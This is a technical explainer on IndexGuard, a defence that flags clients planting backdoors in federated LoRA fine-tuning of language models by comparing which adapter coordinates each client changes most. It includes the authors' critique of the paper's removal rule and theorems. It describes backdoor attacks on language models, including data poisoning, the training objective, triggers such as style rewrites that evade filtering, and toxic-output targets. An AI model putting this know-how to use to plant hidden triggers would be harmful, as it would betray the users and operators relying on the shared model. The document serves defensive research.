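# Detecting backdoored adapters in federated learning by comparing which coordinates clients change most

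## Federated fine-tuning, adapters and hidden triggers

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many owners keep private. Each owner, called a client, may be a hospital, a bank or a phone. The client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes in the model's parameters to a server, which combines the changes from all clients. Organisations now adapt large language models this way because the most suitable text is often scarce, sensitive and scattered across institutions (*FedGraph*, 2026).

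Because the server never sees a client's training data, a dishonest client can teach the shared model a backdoor, which is a hidden reaction to a chosen cue. One way to look for such clients is to compare which of the model's parameters each client changed most, without comparing the sizes of those changes across clients. *INDEXGUARD*, a 2026 paper by Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), turned this idea into a complete method for language models.

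### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure comes from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed it with phones in mind. Training runs in rounds. The server picks a random subset of clients and broadcasts the current model to them. Each client trains that model on its own data, often for several passes, and uploads the result. The server then takes an average in which clients with more examples count for more:

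w(t+1) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ(t+1)

Here wₖ(t+1) is the model that client k sends back, nₖ is its number of training examples, and n is the total over the participating clients. Because all of them started the round from the same w(t), the server can instead take the weighted average of the clients' updates (the difference between what a client returns and what it received) and add it to w(t). Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples and change one parameter by +0.5, +0.1 and 0. The shared parameter changes by 0.05 + 0.03 + 0 = 0.08. Most of that change comes from the client with the fewest examples, because it changed the parameter the most.

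Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks works only if the networks start from the same values. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images each. Their average was a bad model when the two had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. It is therefore essential that clients start every round from the same parameters, and this matters again below, when the server compares clients position by position.

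Clients' data usually differ in kind as well as in amount. Data are called IID (independent and identically distributed) if each client's examples are in effect a random draw from the common pool, and non-IID if they are not. With non-IID data, what suits one client may suit the whole population badly. Experimenters simulate this by dividing a public dataset among clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. A smaller value of its parameter α makes the split more skewed, so one client may receive almost only sports news and another almost only business news. Dogani and colleagues use α = 0.3 by default and vary it between 0.1 and 0.5. Non-IID data are the main source of false alarms when detecting attackers, because an honest client with unusual data also produces an unusual update.

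### Adapters and their coordinates

A language model has hundreds of millions or many billions of parameters, and few clients can afford to train them all. They train an adapter instead, a small set of extra parameters attached to a model that otherwise stays frozen. The usual kind is LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. For a weight matrix W₀ of the original model, LoRA computes with

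W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is a small number such as 8, and α is a fixed scaling constant (unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter). Training changes A and B but not W₀. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is initially zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the original.

In BERT-base, a small language model that recurs in the experiments, each matrix that LoRA adapts measures 768 by 768 and so has 589,824 parameters. With r = 8, the pair A and B has 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288 parameters, or about 2% of that. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general counts as r(n_in + n_out) for the pair and n_in × n_out for the full matrix, so the share falls as matrices get wider. At a width of 4,096, with r still 8, it is about 0.4%. Practitioners commonly attach LoRA to the query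 and value matrices in each attention layer, which help determine how the model relates the words of a text to one another. BERT-base has twelve such layers, so it needs 24 pairs, with 294,912 adapter parameters in total, alongside more than a hundred million frozen ones.

According to *ProtegoFed* (2026), LoRA is also the mainstream choice when clients jointly train a model to follow instructions. The clients and server then exchange only the adapter's parameters. From here on, "update" means a client's adapter after local training minus the adapter it received that round.

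Every client in a run puts adapters of the same rank on the same matrices. The clients can therefore list all the entries of all the A and B matrices in one agreed order (Dogani and colleagues order them by parameter name) and number them from 1 to M. These entries are the monitored coordinates, and each number refers to the same entry of the same matrix for every client.

It is harder to establish that the same cell plays the same role for every client. For any invertible r-by-r matrix R, the pair BR and R⁻¹A has the same product as B and A, so two clients could make an identical change to the model while altering different cells. The broadcast removes most of this ambiguity because each client begins the round from the same A and B and measures its changes from there.

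The split into two factors also complicates averaging. *FLoRA* (2024) points out that a server which averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately gets the wrong answer, because the product of two averages is not the average of the products. For example, using single numbers in place of matrices, if one client has B = A = 1 and another has B = A = 3, the products are 1 and 9, with an average of 5, but the averaged factors give 2 × 2 = 4. Some servers therefore average the products and split the result into a new pair. The numbering still matches across clients because they all receive the same new pair, but it would not match if clients attached adapters in different places, a limitation that Dogani and colleagues acknowledge.

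### Backdoors and their triggers

A backdoored model works normally until its input contains the trigger, then gives the output the attacker chose. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) described the federated version, in which a participant submits an update that keeps the joint model accurate on its main task but gives the attacker control of a second task. With adapters, the frozen model is unchanged, and the whole backdoor is in the adapter matrices A and B.

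The attacker trains on two goals at once. Dogani and colleagues write the objective as minimising the average loss on clean examples plus λ times the average loss on triggered examples, with the attacker's chosen output treated as correct for the triggered ones; λ sets how much the backdoor counts. Triggered examples are usually made by inserting the trigger into ordinary examples and changing their labels to the target. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), for instance, did this to 10% of the examples outside the target class. An honest client can also send a poisoned update, for example a hospital that unknowingly buys a poisoned dataset and trains on it.

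Four kinds of textual trigger recur in the experiments. The names in the second column are those of the published attacks.

| Trigger | Attack | What changes in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | RIPPLES | One of the strings "cf", "tq", "mn", "bb" or "mb" appears in it |
| Inserted sentence | InsertSent | A fixed sentence appears in it, such as "I watched this 3D movie with my friends last Friday." |
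| Sentence structure | Syntactic, or HiddenKiller | A paraphrasing program recasts it as subordinate clause, comma, subject, predicate: "When the film ended, the audience left." |
| Writing style | StyleBkd | A style-transfer program rewrites it in the manner of the Bible |

A trigger can be a style, such as a biblical tone, or a sentence structure, such as an opening subordinate clause. These triggers roughly preserve the text's meaning and, unlike a rare word or an inserted sentence, leave no fixed string that a search could find. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reports that the style attack has a success rate above 90% and is strongly resistant to ONION, a defence that filters suspicious words out of the input.

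The attacks mostly target two classification tasks. The attacker wants the model to answer "positive" on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and "World" on AG News, a set of news items sorted by topic. Two other datasets train a model to follow instructions, and there the attacker wants toxic replies. The trigger is the odd token "SolidGoldMagikarp" in one and a sentence that mentions Manchester United in the other.

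### How a backdoor spreads while accuracy holds

An attacked model's clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Its attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which it gives the attacker's target output. This rate is most informative when the inputs' true class is not the target. If the target is "positive", for example, a model without a backdoor would also give that label to a good review.

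Dogani and colleagues used both in the small experiment that motivates their work. They simulated ten clients, two of them attackers, and each attacker poisoned 5% of its own data with the inserted-sentence trigger. If all ten clients hold equal amounts of data, 1% of the training examples carry the trigger. They ran the experiment with BERT-base on SST-2 and with Llama-2-7B on AG News, for about thirty rounds. In both runs the attack success rate climbed quickly and approached 1.0, while clean accuracy stayed largely stable.

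This is likely because the attackers train the same response to the trigger every round, while the other eight clients rarely see the trigger in their own data, so their training does little to undo it. An operator who tests the shared model on ordinary held-out examples sees good performance and no sign of the attack.

Two runs with one kind of trigger show that this can happen, but not how often. The plots also include no run without attackers, so "stable" means only that accuracy changed little from round to round, and the attack may still have lowered it by a point or two. Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre (2025) provide a closer comparison from image recognition in *Watch Out for the Lifespan*. They fine-tuned a vision model on satellite photographs with 100 clients, five of them compromised, and used small image patches as triggers. The attacks did not affect accuracy on ordinary images.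 For language models, *FedGraph* reports that current backdoor attacks are highly effective in federated fine-tuning.

The AUC measures how well a detector ranks attackers above benign clients. The detector gives each client a score for how suspicious it looks, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacker scores higher than a randomly chosen benign client. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0. Most of the detection experiments by Dogani and colleagues have 30 clients, six of them attackers, which makes 6 × 24 = 144 pairs to rank, so a single pair in the wrong order lowers the AUC by about 0.007. The AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off score for rejecting clients, so a detector with a perfect AUC will still reject honest clients if its cut-off is too low. Plain detection accuracy does depend on the cut-off, but a detector that labels all 30 clients benign is 80% accurate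 without finding any attackers.

### Secure aggregation and the conflict it creates

The server could inspect each update for backdoors before averaging, but this would compromise users' privacy. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. Such models commonly have at least one parameter per word whose entry in the update is non-zero only if the user typed that word, so anyone who reads the update can list the words the user recently typed.

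The server needs only the sum of the clients' updates, and secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows it only that sum. In the simplest version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its value and the other subtracts. Take three clients with the values 5, 7 and 9, and let all arithmetic wrap around at 100. Clients 1 and 2 agree on 30, clients 1 and 3 on 88, and clients 2 and 3 on 41. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds and the other subtracts. Client 1 sends 5 + 30 + 88, which wraps to 23. Client 2 sends 7 − 30 + 41 = 18. Client 3 sends 9 − 88 − 41, which wraps to 80. The server receives 23, 18 and 80, which look like random numbers, and their sum wraps to 21, the true total.

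For real updates, the clients mask every entry of a long vector in this way. The full protocol can also recover the sum when up to a third of the phones drop out midway. Bonawitz and colleagues analyse it on the assumption that all users follow the rules. It protects the clients from a curious server but doesn't protect the model from a malicious client, whose vector is added to the sum like any other.

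Secure aggregation conflicts with most defences against federated backdoors, because they compare the values in individual updates and the protocol hides those values. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed in 2018 that secure aggregation makes the attacker's work easier, since the server can neither detect an anomalous update nor trace it to the client who sent it. Giving up the protocol would not be enough to solve the problem. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that traditional statistical defences fail on adapters even though they read the values in individual updates.

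Dogani and colleagues propose that each client send the server the positions of its K largest changes, without their sizes or signs, before secure aggregation starts. Clients that planted the same trigger should have changed many of the same coordinates, so the server looks for a group whose lists overlap unusually heavily, excludes that group, and runs secure aggregation on the rest. Positions disclose far less than full updates do, but they can still leak private data. In the keyboard example, the user's words leaked through the positions of the non-zero entries alone.

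## How the index-set comparison works

In a small example, an adapter has 40 monitored coordinates, and each of five clients reports the positions of its K = 4 largest changes. Clients 1 and 2 are attackers who planted the same trigger, and clients 3, 4 and 5 are honest.

During local training, client 1 changed coordinate 8 by −0.09, coordinate 19 by +0.07, coordinate 33 by −0.05 and coordinate 3 by +0.03. It changed every other coordinate by less than 0.03. It sends the server the list 3, 8, 19, 33, without the values or signs. The other clients do the same, and the server calculates the fraction of the four positions that each pair of clients shares.

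| Client | Index set | Overlap with 1 | with 2 | with 3 | with 4 | with 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (attacker) | 3, 8, 19, 33 | – | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 (attacker) | 8, 19, 33, 40 | 0.75 | – | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3, 12, 21, 27 | 0.25 | 0 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3, 12, 30, 36 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3, 21, 30, 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |

The two attackers share three of their four positions. Any two honest clients share two, because they are learning the same task. An attacker and an honest client share at most one. The server therefore finds two groups, {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. The average overlap is 0.75 in the smaller group and 0.50 in the larger one, and the server treats this higher overlap as a sign of a shared trigger. It excludes clients 1 and 2, and the other three combine their updates by secure aggregation.

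IndexGuard follows the same steps on adapters with hundreds of thousands or millions of coordinates.

### What a client computes and sends

In round t, client i trains the broadcast adapter θ(t) on its own data (three passes by default in the experiments) and computes its update:

Δᵢ = θᵢ(t+1) − θ(t)

The client then takes the absolute value of every entry of Δᵢ and finds the K largest. Their positions form the index set Sᵢ, which is all the client sends at this stage. Finding the K largest of M numbers takes work proportional to M, because it doesn't require sorting them all.

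The monitored coordinates all belong to LoRA pairs on the query and value matrices. Dogani and colleagues chose these matrices partly because their updates had proved especially useful for recognising backdoors with PEFTGuard, an earlier detector that uses an adapter's actual values.

Absolute values discard the direction of a change. If one client raises a coordinate and another lowers it by the same amount, their index sets agree there even though the two changes cancel in the average. The index set also doesn't show the overall size of an update. A client that multiplies all its changes by ten sends the same set, so an attacker can't hide by rescaling. But the server can't tell from the set that this client's update will dominate the average, and secure aggregation stops it from finding out later.

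Some parts of an adapter may also change more than others in every client, whatever data the client has. Coordinates from those parts would then fill most of each client's list. To prevent this, Dogani and colleagues let the server divide K into separate quotas for each layer, or for the query and value matrices.

### From index sets to clusters

For each pair of clients, the server counts the shared positions and divides by K:

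overlap(i, j) = |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / K

The result runs from 0 for disjoint sets to 1 for identical ones. If two clients picked their positions at random, each of client i's K positions would have a K/M chance of being in client j's set, so the expected number of shared positions would be K²/M and the expected overlap would be K/M. In the toy example this is 4/40, or 0.10.

Real overlaps should be well above this, because the clients start from the same adapter and train on related tasks. An overlap is therefore hard to interpret on its own, so the server has to compare it with the overlaps among other clients in the same round.

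Thirty clients make 435 pairs. The server records the overlap for each pair in a matrix, converts each overlap to a distance (1 − overlap), and applies hierarchical clustering. Each client starts as its own cluster, and the server repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until a preset number L remain. With average linkage, the distance between two clusters is the average distance over all pairs with one member from each cluster. Dogani and colleagues name average linkage for one variant of their method, and the worked examples here assume it.

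In the toy example, clients 1 and 2 merge first, at a distance of 0.25. Two of the honest clients merge next, at 0.50, and the remaining one joins them at the same distance. Merging stops there because L = 2. The two remaining clusters are about 0.83 apart.

Experiments in which all attackers share a trigger use L = 2 clusters. The clustering therefore returns two clusters in every round, even if all the clients are honest, so the server needs a further test to decide whether the smaller cluster is suspicious.

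### Which cluster the server removes

The test uses cohesion, the average overlap between members of a cluster. For a cluster C with at least two members,

cohesion(C) = (sum of overlap(i, j) over all pairs in C) / (number of pairs in C)

The server assumes that the largest cluster is the honest majority and never removes it. It removes any other cluster that meets two conditions:

- cohesion(C) ≥ median cohesion of all clusters + γ, with γ = 0.05
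- size of C ≤ β × size of the largest cluster, with β = 0.7

With two clusters, the first condition requires the smaller cluster's cohesion to exceed the larger's by at least 2γ. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so the smaller cluster's own cohesion raises the threshold it has to meet. If the smaller cluster has cohesion a and the larger has cohesion b, the condition is a ≥ (a + b)/2 + 0.05, which simplifies to a − b ≥ 0.10. In the toy example, the median of 0.75 and 0.50 is 0.625, so the threshold is 0.675, and the attackers' cohesion of 0.75 exceeds it. They also meet the size condition, since there are two of them and the limit is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

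The size condition protects honest minorities. Suppose 17 hospitals in a federation write their notes in one language and 13 in another. The 13 might well form their own cluster with high cohesion, and removing them would deprive the model of almost half its data. The server keeps them because 13 is more than the cap of 0.7 × 17 = 11.9. The condition also protects attackers if there are enough of them. Among 30 clients, the server can remove a cluster of up to 12 but not one of 13. Dogani and colleagues tried four values of β between 0.5 and 0.8 on one model and one trigger. Accuracy was highest at 0.7, though it never fell below 98.4%.

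The rule can only detect attackers whose index sets resemble each other, so it misses a lone attacker. If the attacker's index set is unlike all the others, the attacker ends up in a cluster by itself, and the rule can't remove a one-member cluster because it has no pairs and therefore no cohesion. If the index set resembles the honest ones, the attacker ends up in the majority cluster, which the server never removes.

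A single honest client with unusual data can also keep the server from isolating the attackers. With L = 2, there is only one cluster besides the majority. If the unusual client overlaps less with the honest group than the attackers do, average linkage merges the attackers with the honest group first and leaves the unusual client by itself. The server then has a cluster of one, which it can't remove, and a majority cluster that contains all the attackers. A larger L would allow separate clusters for the attackers and the unusual client, but it would also split the honest majority into smaller clusters, some of which might look unusually cohesive.

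### Excluding clients before the sum

After the server chooses which clients to remove, it announces the list of those that remain. Only these clients take part in secure aggregation, and the server adds their combined update to θ(t) as usual.

The server has to exclude clients before secure aggregation starts, because afterwards it can access only the total of the clients' updates. If it excludes an honest client by mistake, that round's model update includes nothing the client learned from its data.

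The server clusters the clients afresh each round, using no information from earlier rounds, so a client it excluded in round 5 can return in round 6.

A client sends its index set first and its masked update later, in a separate message, and the basic protocol does not check that the two match. A dishonest client could therefore report an innocent-looking list and then submit a poisoned update. Dogani and colleagues assume honest reports in the core protocol and propose cryptographic proofs as an extension to deal with dishonest ones.

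### How the server chooses K

K should be large enough to include the coordinates that the trigger affects, but a larger K also increases overlap by chance. If K equaled M, every client would report every position and all overlaps would be 1. Dogani and colleagues propose setting K once, in a short warm-up before training, using a two-part rule.

The first part concerns coverage, the share of a client's total change that its K largest changes account for:

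coverageᵢ(K) = (sum of the K largest |Δᵢ[m]|) / (sum of all |Δᵢ[m]|)

Client 1 in the toy example has four large changes with absolute values of 0.09, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.03, which add up to 0.24. Suppose the absolute values of its other 36 changes add up to 0.04. Then K = 3 covers 0.21/0.28, or 75%, and K = 4 covers 0.24/0.28, or about 86%. If the target is 85%, the client needs K = 4. Coverage never falls as K grows, so a client with millions of coordinates can find the smallest sufficient K quickly with a binary search.

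The second part is a stability check. The client computes its changes several times, either on different random samples of its data or over neighbouring stretches of training, and measures how much the resulting index sets overlap. Suppose client 1 does this three times with K = 4 and obtains 3, 8, 19, 33 twice and 8, 19, 27, 33 once. The three pairwise overlaps are 1, 0.75 and 0.75, which average 0.83. If the target is 0.8, K = 4 passes. If the average is below the target, the client raises K until the average meets the target or K reaches a preset maximum. Without this check, a client's index set might depend mostly on which examples it happened to draw, and comparing such sets between clients would be pointless.

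Each client arrives at its own K this way. The server takes the median, caps it at the maximum and has every client use the result. As long as attackers are a minority, they can't move the median outside the range of the honest clients' values.

It is hard to judge how well the rule works. Dogani and colleagues list coverage targets of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, stability targets of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and fixed values of K at 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of M for comparison. They write that the rule typically does better than the larger fixed fractions, but they give no numbers. They also do not state which K they used in the detection experiments.

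### The value of K that the timings imply

The published timings make it possible to work K out. What follows is arithmetic from those timings, not a value that the paper gives.

For example, Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with about three billion parameters, has 28 layers, each with a 3,072 by 3,072 query matrix and a 3,072 by 1,024 value matrix. With rank 8, each layer has 8 × (3,072 + 3,072) + 8 × (3,072 + 1,024) = 81,920 adapter parameters, so M = 28 × 81,920 = 2,293,760.

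Dogani and colleagues report that sending the adapter updates at 300 megabits per second takes 7.340032 seconds, which is exactly the time 30 clients need if each sends M numbers of 32 bits, one client after another. For the index sets they report 0.504627 seconds. A position between 1 and M = 2,293,760 takes 22 bits, so 30 clients sending 229,376 positions each would need the same time. The timings therefore fit K = 229,376, which is M/10.

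For BERT-base, K also works out to one tenth of M, rounded down. M is 294,912 and each position takes 19 bits, so 30 clients would need the reported 0.056033 seconds to send 29,491 positions each.

BERT's update is slightly larger than its monitored part. The reported 0.948640 seconds fits 296,450 numbers per client, which is 1,538 more than M. A two-class output layer for BERT has 1,538 parameters (768 × 2 weights and 2 biases). If the extra numbers are this layer, the BERT clients also train and send an output layer that the detector doesn't monitor, and an attacker's changes there would never appear in an index set.

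The coverage and stability rule is unlikely to produce exactly one tenth for two such different models. More likely, the experiments, or at least the timings, used a fixed fraction, or the rule reached a maximum of M/10 both times. It could easily reach that maximum. If a client's changes followed a normal distribution, the tenth of the coordinates with the largest changes would account for only about 26% of the total change, and 85% coverage would require the largest 57%. Real changes may be more concentrated, but they would have to be much more concentrated for a tenth of the coordinates to be enough.

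At K = M/10, the overlap expected by chance is 0.10. Two Llama clients that chose their 229,376 positions at random would share about 22,900 of them.

The chance level could be higher still if large changes were confined to one part of the adapter. For example, the B matrices hold 40% of Llama's monitored coordinates, so if every client's largest changes fell in B, random choice within B would give an overlap of 0.25. Any overlap above 0.10 could therefore reflect the adapter's general structure alone, rather than the task or the trigger.

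### Communication and computing costs

For Llama-3.2-3B, an index set of this size takes about 0.63 megabytes, or about 7% of the 9.2 megabytes that the update takes at 32 bits per number. For BERT-base, the share is about 6%. Clients could shrink the message further by sending one bit per coordinate instead of a list of indices, with a 1 for each position in the set. For Llama, this would take 2,293,760 bits, or 0.29 megabytes, which is less than half the size of the list.

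The added time is negligible compared with the training time. Dogani and colleagues give these times for one round at 300 megabits per second.

| Step | BERT-base | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Local training | 98.6 s | 809.9 s |
| Sending the updates | 0.95 s | 7.34 s |
| Finding the K largest changes | 0.13 s | 0.46 s |
| Sending the index sets | 0.06 s | 0.50 s |
| Comparing and clustering on the server | 0.003 s | 0.006 s |

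Finding and sending the index sets adds 0.19% to the time of a round for BERT and 0.12% for Llama. On a slower connection of 100 megabits per second, this rises to 0.29% and 0.24%. The number of pairs to compare grows roughly with the square of the number of clients, from 435 for 30 clients to 4,950 for 100, but the comparison takes only a few milliseconds, so this growth is manageable.

These figures cover the basic protocol, in which clients send plain positions. Hashing the positions to hide them from the server, or proving that a list is correct, adds overhead.

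### The rule applied to a published overlap matrix

Dogani and colleagues print the full overlap matrix for one run, so readers can do the server's calculation by hand. The run used Llama-3.2-3B on AG News with 30 clients, nine of them attackers who shared the writing-style trigger. The values below are computed from that matrix, which is printed to two decimal places.

| Pairs of clients | Mean overlap | Lowest | Highest |
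|---|---|---|---|
| Two attackers | 0.331 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Two honest clients | 0.285 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| One attacker and one honest client | 0.238 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

If K was M/10 here too, even an attacker and an honest client share at least twice as many positions as they would if both chose at random from all the coordinates. But each of the 30 clients overlaps more, on average, with its own group than with the other, so average linkage with L = 2 should separate the nine attackers from the 21 honest clients correctly. The least typical honest client has an average overlap of about 0.27 with the other honest ones, not far above the 0.24 between the groups. A client with somewhat stranger data could have ended up in a cluster by itself, leaving the attackers in the majority cluster.

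The next step fails to flag the attackers. Their cluster has a cohesion of 0.331 and the honest cluster has 0.285, so the median is 0.308, and adding γ = 0.05 gives a threshold of 0.358. The attackers' cluster meets the size condition, with nine members against a limit of 14.7, but its cohesion is below the threshold. It exceeds the honest cluster's cohesion by only about 0.045, and the rule requires 0.10. The server would remove nobody, and all nine attackers would take part in secure aggregation.

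This is hard to reconcile with the 100% detection accuracy that the same paper reports for this trigger on AG News, in runs that by default have six attackers among 30 clients. In the run with nine attackers, a server that removes nobody labels 21 of 30 clients correctly, or 70%. A score based on cohesion ranks all nine attackers above all 21 honest clients here, so the AUC would be a perfect 1.0 and would not reveal that the server catches no one.

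There are several possible explanations. The paper doesn't say which round the matrix comes from, and the gap may be wider in other rounds. The experiments may have used a smaller margin than the stated one, although γ would have to be below about 0.023 to catch these attackers. They may instead have used a different rule. Dogani and colleagues describe a variant for attackers with different triggers, in which the server removes the cluster that overlaps least with the majority if no cluster meets the tests. With two clusters, that variant would remove the nine attackers here, but it would also remove honest clients in every round without an attack.

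Anyone implementing the method should therefore check the removal rule and the value of γ against the code linked in the paper. The clustering works on this matrix, but a fixed margin of 0.05 is too wide when the average overlaps of the three kinds of pair are all within 0.10 of one another.

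## What the theorems guarantee

Dogani and colleagues support their detector with four mathematical results. The first three describe how index sets behave when two clients overlap, when training is noisy and when changes are rescaled. The fourth, the separation theorem, gives a condition under which attackers with a shared trigger overlap more with one another than honest clients do. The proofs are short and most are correct, but an adapter with millions of coordinates can hardly meet the conditions they require.

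Let s(1) denote the largest absolute change in a client's update, s(2) the next largest, and so on down to s(M). The index set contains the positions of s(1) to s(K). The boundary gap g = s(K) − s(K+1) is the difference between the smallest change whose position is in the set and the largest whose position is not.

### Shared positions imply shared change

Suppose two clients overlap by at least ρ, and let κ = s(1)/s(K) be the ratio between the largest and smallest changes on one client's list. For that client,

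change at the shared positions ≥ (ρ/κ) × change at all K positions

The clients share at least ρK positions, each with a change of at least s(K), so the shared changes add up to at least ρK·s(K). All K changes add up to at most K·s(1), which equals κK·s(K). The shared changes therefore make up at least ρ/κ of the total.

In the toy example, client 1's listed changes range from 0.03 to 0.09, so κ = 3. Its overlap with client 2 is 0.75, which guarantees that the shared positions hold at least 25% of client 1's listed change, and they actually hold 88%.

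If a client's changes follow a normal distribution and K = M/10, the value that the timings imply, then κ is about 3.1 for a Llama-3.2-3B adapter with 2,293,760 coordinates, and an overlap of 0.285 guarantees only 9% of the listed change. The normal model, which the estimates below also use, is a rough illustration that Dogani and colleagues do not assume.

### When an index set survives noise

Clients train on random batches, so a client that trained twice from the same starting point would get slightly different changes. The stability theorem assumes that each coordinate's change carries an independent random error, and that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then

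Pr(the index set changes) ≤ 2M · exp(−g² / 8σ²)

If no error exceeds g/2, every listed change stays above the midpoint of the gap and every unlisted one stays below it, so the set stays the same. The chance that a given error exceeds g/2 is at most 2·exp(−g²/8σ²). Summing this over all M coordinates gives the bound.

A bound of 1 or more on a probability carries no information. For M = 2,293,760, the bound falls below 1 only when g exceeds σ·√(8 ln 2M), or about 11.1σ, and below 5% only when g exceeds 12.1σ.

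Neighbouring values among millions lie far closer together than that. In the normal model, the K-th and next values differ on average by about two millionths of the standard deviation of the client's changes. For the guarantee to hold, the noise would therefore have to be about five million times smaller than a typical change. A sharper proof would not help much, because errors about as large as the gap can swap the two coordinates at the boundary.

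Dogani and colleagues suggest smoothing the changes across rounds with a moving average. An average that puts 90% of its weight on the past reduces independent noise to about 23% of its original size, which is far from enough. Their own stability check for choosing K does not require identical index sets.

The detector may work even if a client's index set repeats only partially. If no error exceeds e, any coordinate whose true change is more than 2e above s(K+1) stays in the index set, because it still ranks above all M − K coordinates that were outside it. If the noise has σ equal to 2% of a typical change, the largest of 2.3 million errors is around 10% of a typical change. In the normal model, at least 65% of the index set then stays the same even if every error falls in the worst place. On average about 98% stays the same, or about 84% with ten times as much noise. Two index sets from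 the same client would almost never match exactly, but they would still be similar enough to compare.

### When rescaling matters

Rescaling all of a client's changes equally leaves its index set unchanged. The third result covers uneven rescaling, in which each change is multiplied by its own factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. The set stays the same if g > 2δ·s(K). After rescaling, a listed change is at least (1 − δ)·s(K) and an unlisted one is at most (1 + δ)·s(K+1). The condition ensures that the first bound is larger than the second.

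This condition also depends on the tiny boundary gap. In the normal model, δ would have to be below one millionth.

When the condition fails, Dogani and colleagues say that only changes between s(K)/(1 + δ) and s(K)/(1 − δ) can move on or off the list. That range is too narrow. For example, with K = 1, δ = 0.1 and changes of 1 and 0.85, the first can shrink to 0.90 while the second grows to 0.935 and replaces it, even though 0.85 is below the stated limit of 0.909. The correct lower limit is s(K)·(1 − δ)/(1 + δ), or 0.818 here. The general point still holds, because mild rescaling affects only coordinates near the boundary. With δ = 0.05, at least 69% of the set stays in the normal model.

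### How much overlap chance produces

If two clients each picked K of M positions at random, the number they shared would follow a hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. With p = K/M, the shared fraction of the K positions would have mean p and a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)²/K).

In the toy example, the mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.14. Two random clients would share three or more of their four positions about once in 600 tries. For Llama, the mean is the same, but the standard deviation is only 0.0006.

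With lists this long, a test against chance can't identify attackers. In the overlap matrix examined earlier, even the average overlap between an attacker and an honest client, 0.238, is more than 200 standard deviations above chance. Every pair of clients would fail the test. Overlaps between honest clients range from 0.24 to 0.33, a spread of about 150 times the chance standard deviation, so nearly all of this variation must come from differences between the clients. The server needs to know how much honest clients vary, which it can't calculate from a formula.

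### The separation theorem

The theorem rests on the idea that a shared trigger leaves an imprint, a set T of K_T coordinates that training on the trigger changes strongly in every attacker's adapter. It uses these quantities:

- δ_A is the largest chance that an attacker's index set misses any part of T.
- η is the largest expected share of an honest client's index set that falls in T.
- ρ_B is the average overlap between two honest clients' noise-free index sets, meaning the sets they would report if training had no random errors.
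- δ_B is the largest chance that noise changes an honest client's index set in any way.

The chance that at least one of two attackers misses part of T is at most 2δ_A. If neither does, they share all K_T imprint coordinates, so their average overlap is at least (1 − 2δ_A)·K_T/K.

For two honest clients, the chance that noise changes at least one set is at most 2δ_B. In that case their overlap could be as high as 1, and otherwise it equals the noise-free overlap. Their average overlap is therefore at most ρ_B + 2δ_B. Attackers are more cohesive than honest clients whenever

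(1 − 2δ_A) · K_T/K > ρ_B + 2δ_B

The theorem also caps the average overlap between an attacker and an honest client at ρ_BA + η + δ_A, where ρ_BA is the noise-free overlap between the two groups, but this cap does not follow from the assumptions. Suppose K = 2, every attacker reports coordinates 1 and 2, and T contains only coordinate 1. An honest client's noise-free set is {3, 4}, but its changes at 2, 3 and 4 are almost equal, so noise makes it equally likely to report any two of the three. Here ρ_BA, η and δ_A are all zero, so the cap is zero. But the honest client reports coordinate 2 two-thirds of the time, so the average overlap is 1/3. A correct cap has to allow for noise in the honest client's set and in the whole of the attacker's set. The inequality between the two groups' cohesion doesn't use the cap and still holds.

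### How large the imprint would have to be

The honest clients in the published matrix overlap by 0.285 on average. Setting ρ_B to this value gives the smallest imprint that satisfies the theorem when K = 229,376.

| δ_A | δ_B | Smallest K_T/K | Imprint coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.285 | 65,000 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.356 | 82,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.481 | 110,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.981 | 225,000 |
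| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.606 | impossible |

Without noise, the trigger would have to account for more than 28.5% of every attacker's list. The requirement becomes impossible to meet once δ_B passes 0.36, because the left side of the inequality cannot exceed 1. In practice, δ_B is close to 1, since noise almost always changes at least one of 229,376 positions. The right side is then about 2.3, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

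The bound on honest overlap can be easily corrected for noise. Let ε_B be the average share of an honest client's index set that noise replaces. Each replaced position can add at most one shared position, so the honest overlap is at most ρ_B + 2ε_B. With noise at 2% of a typical change, the 2ε_B term is only about 0.03 in the normal model. The attackers' side needs less correction because the imprint doesn't have to lie near the boundary. If the trigger pushes every coordinate in T about ten σ above the boundary, the index set will usually include all of T, and δ_A stays small.

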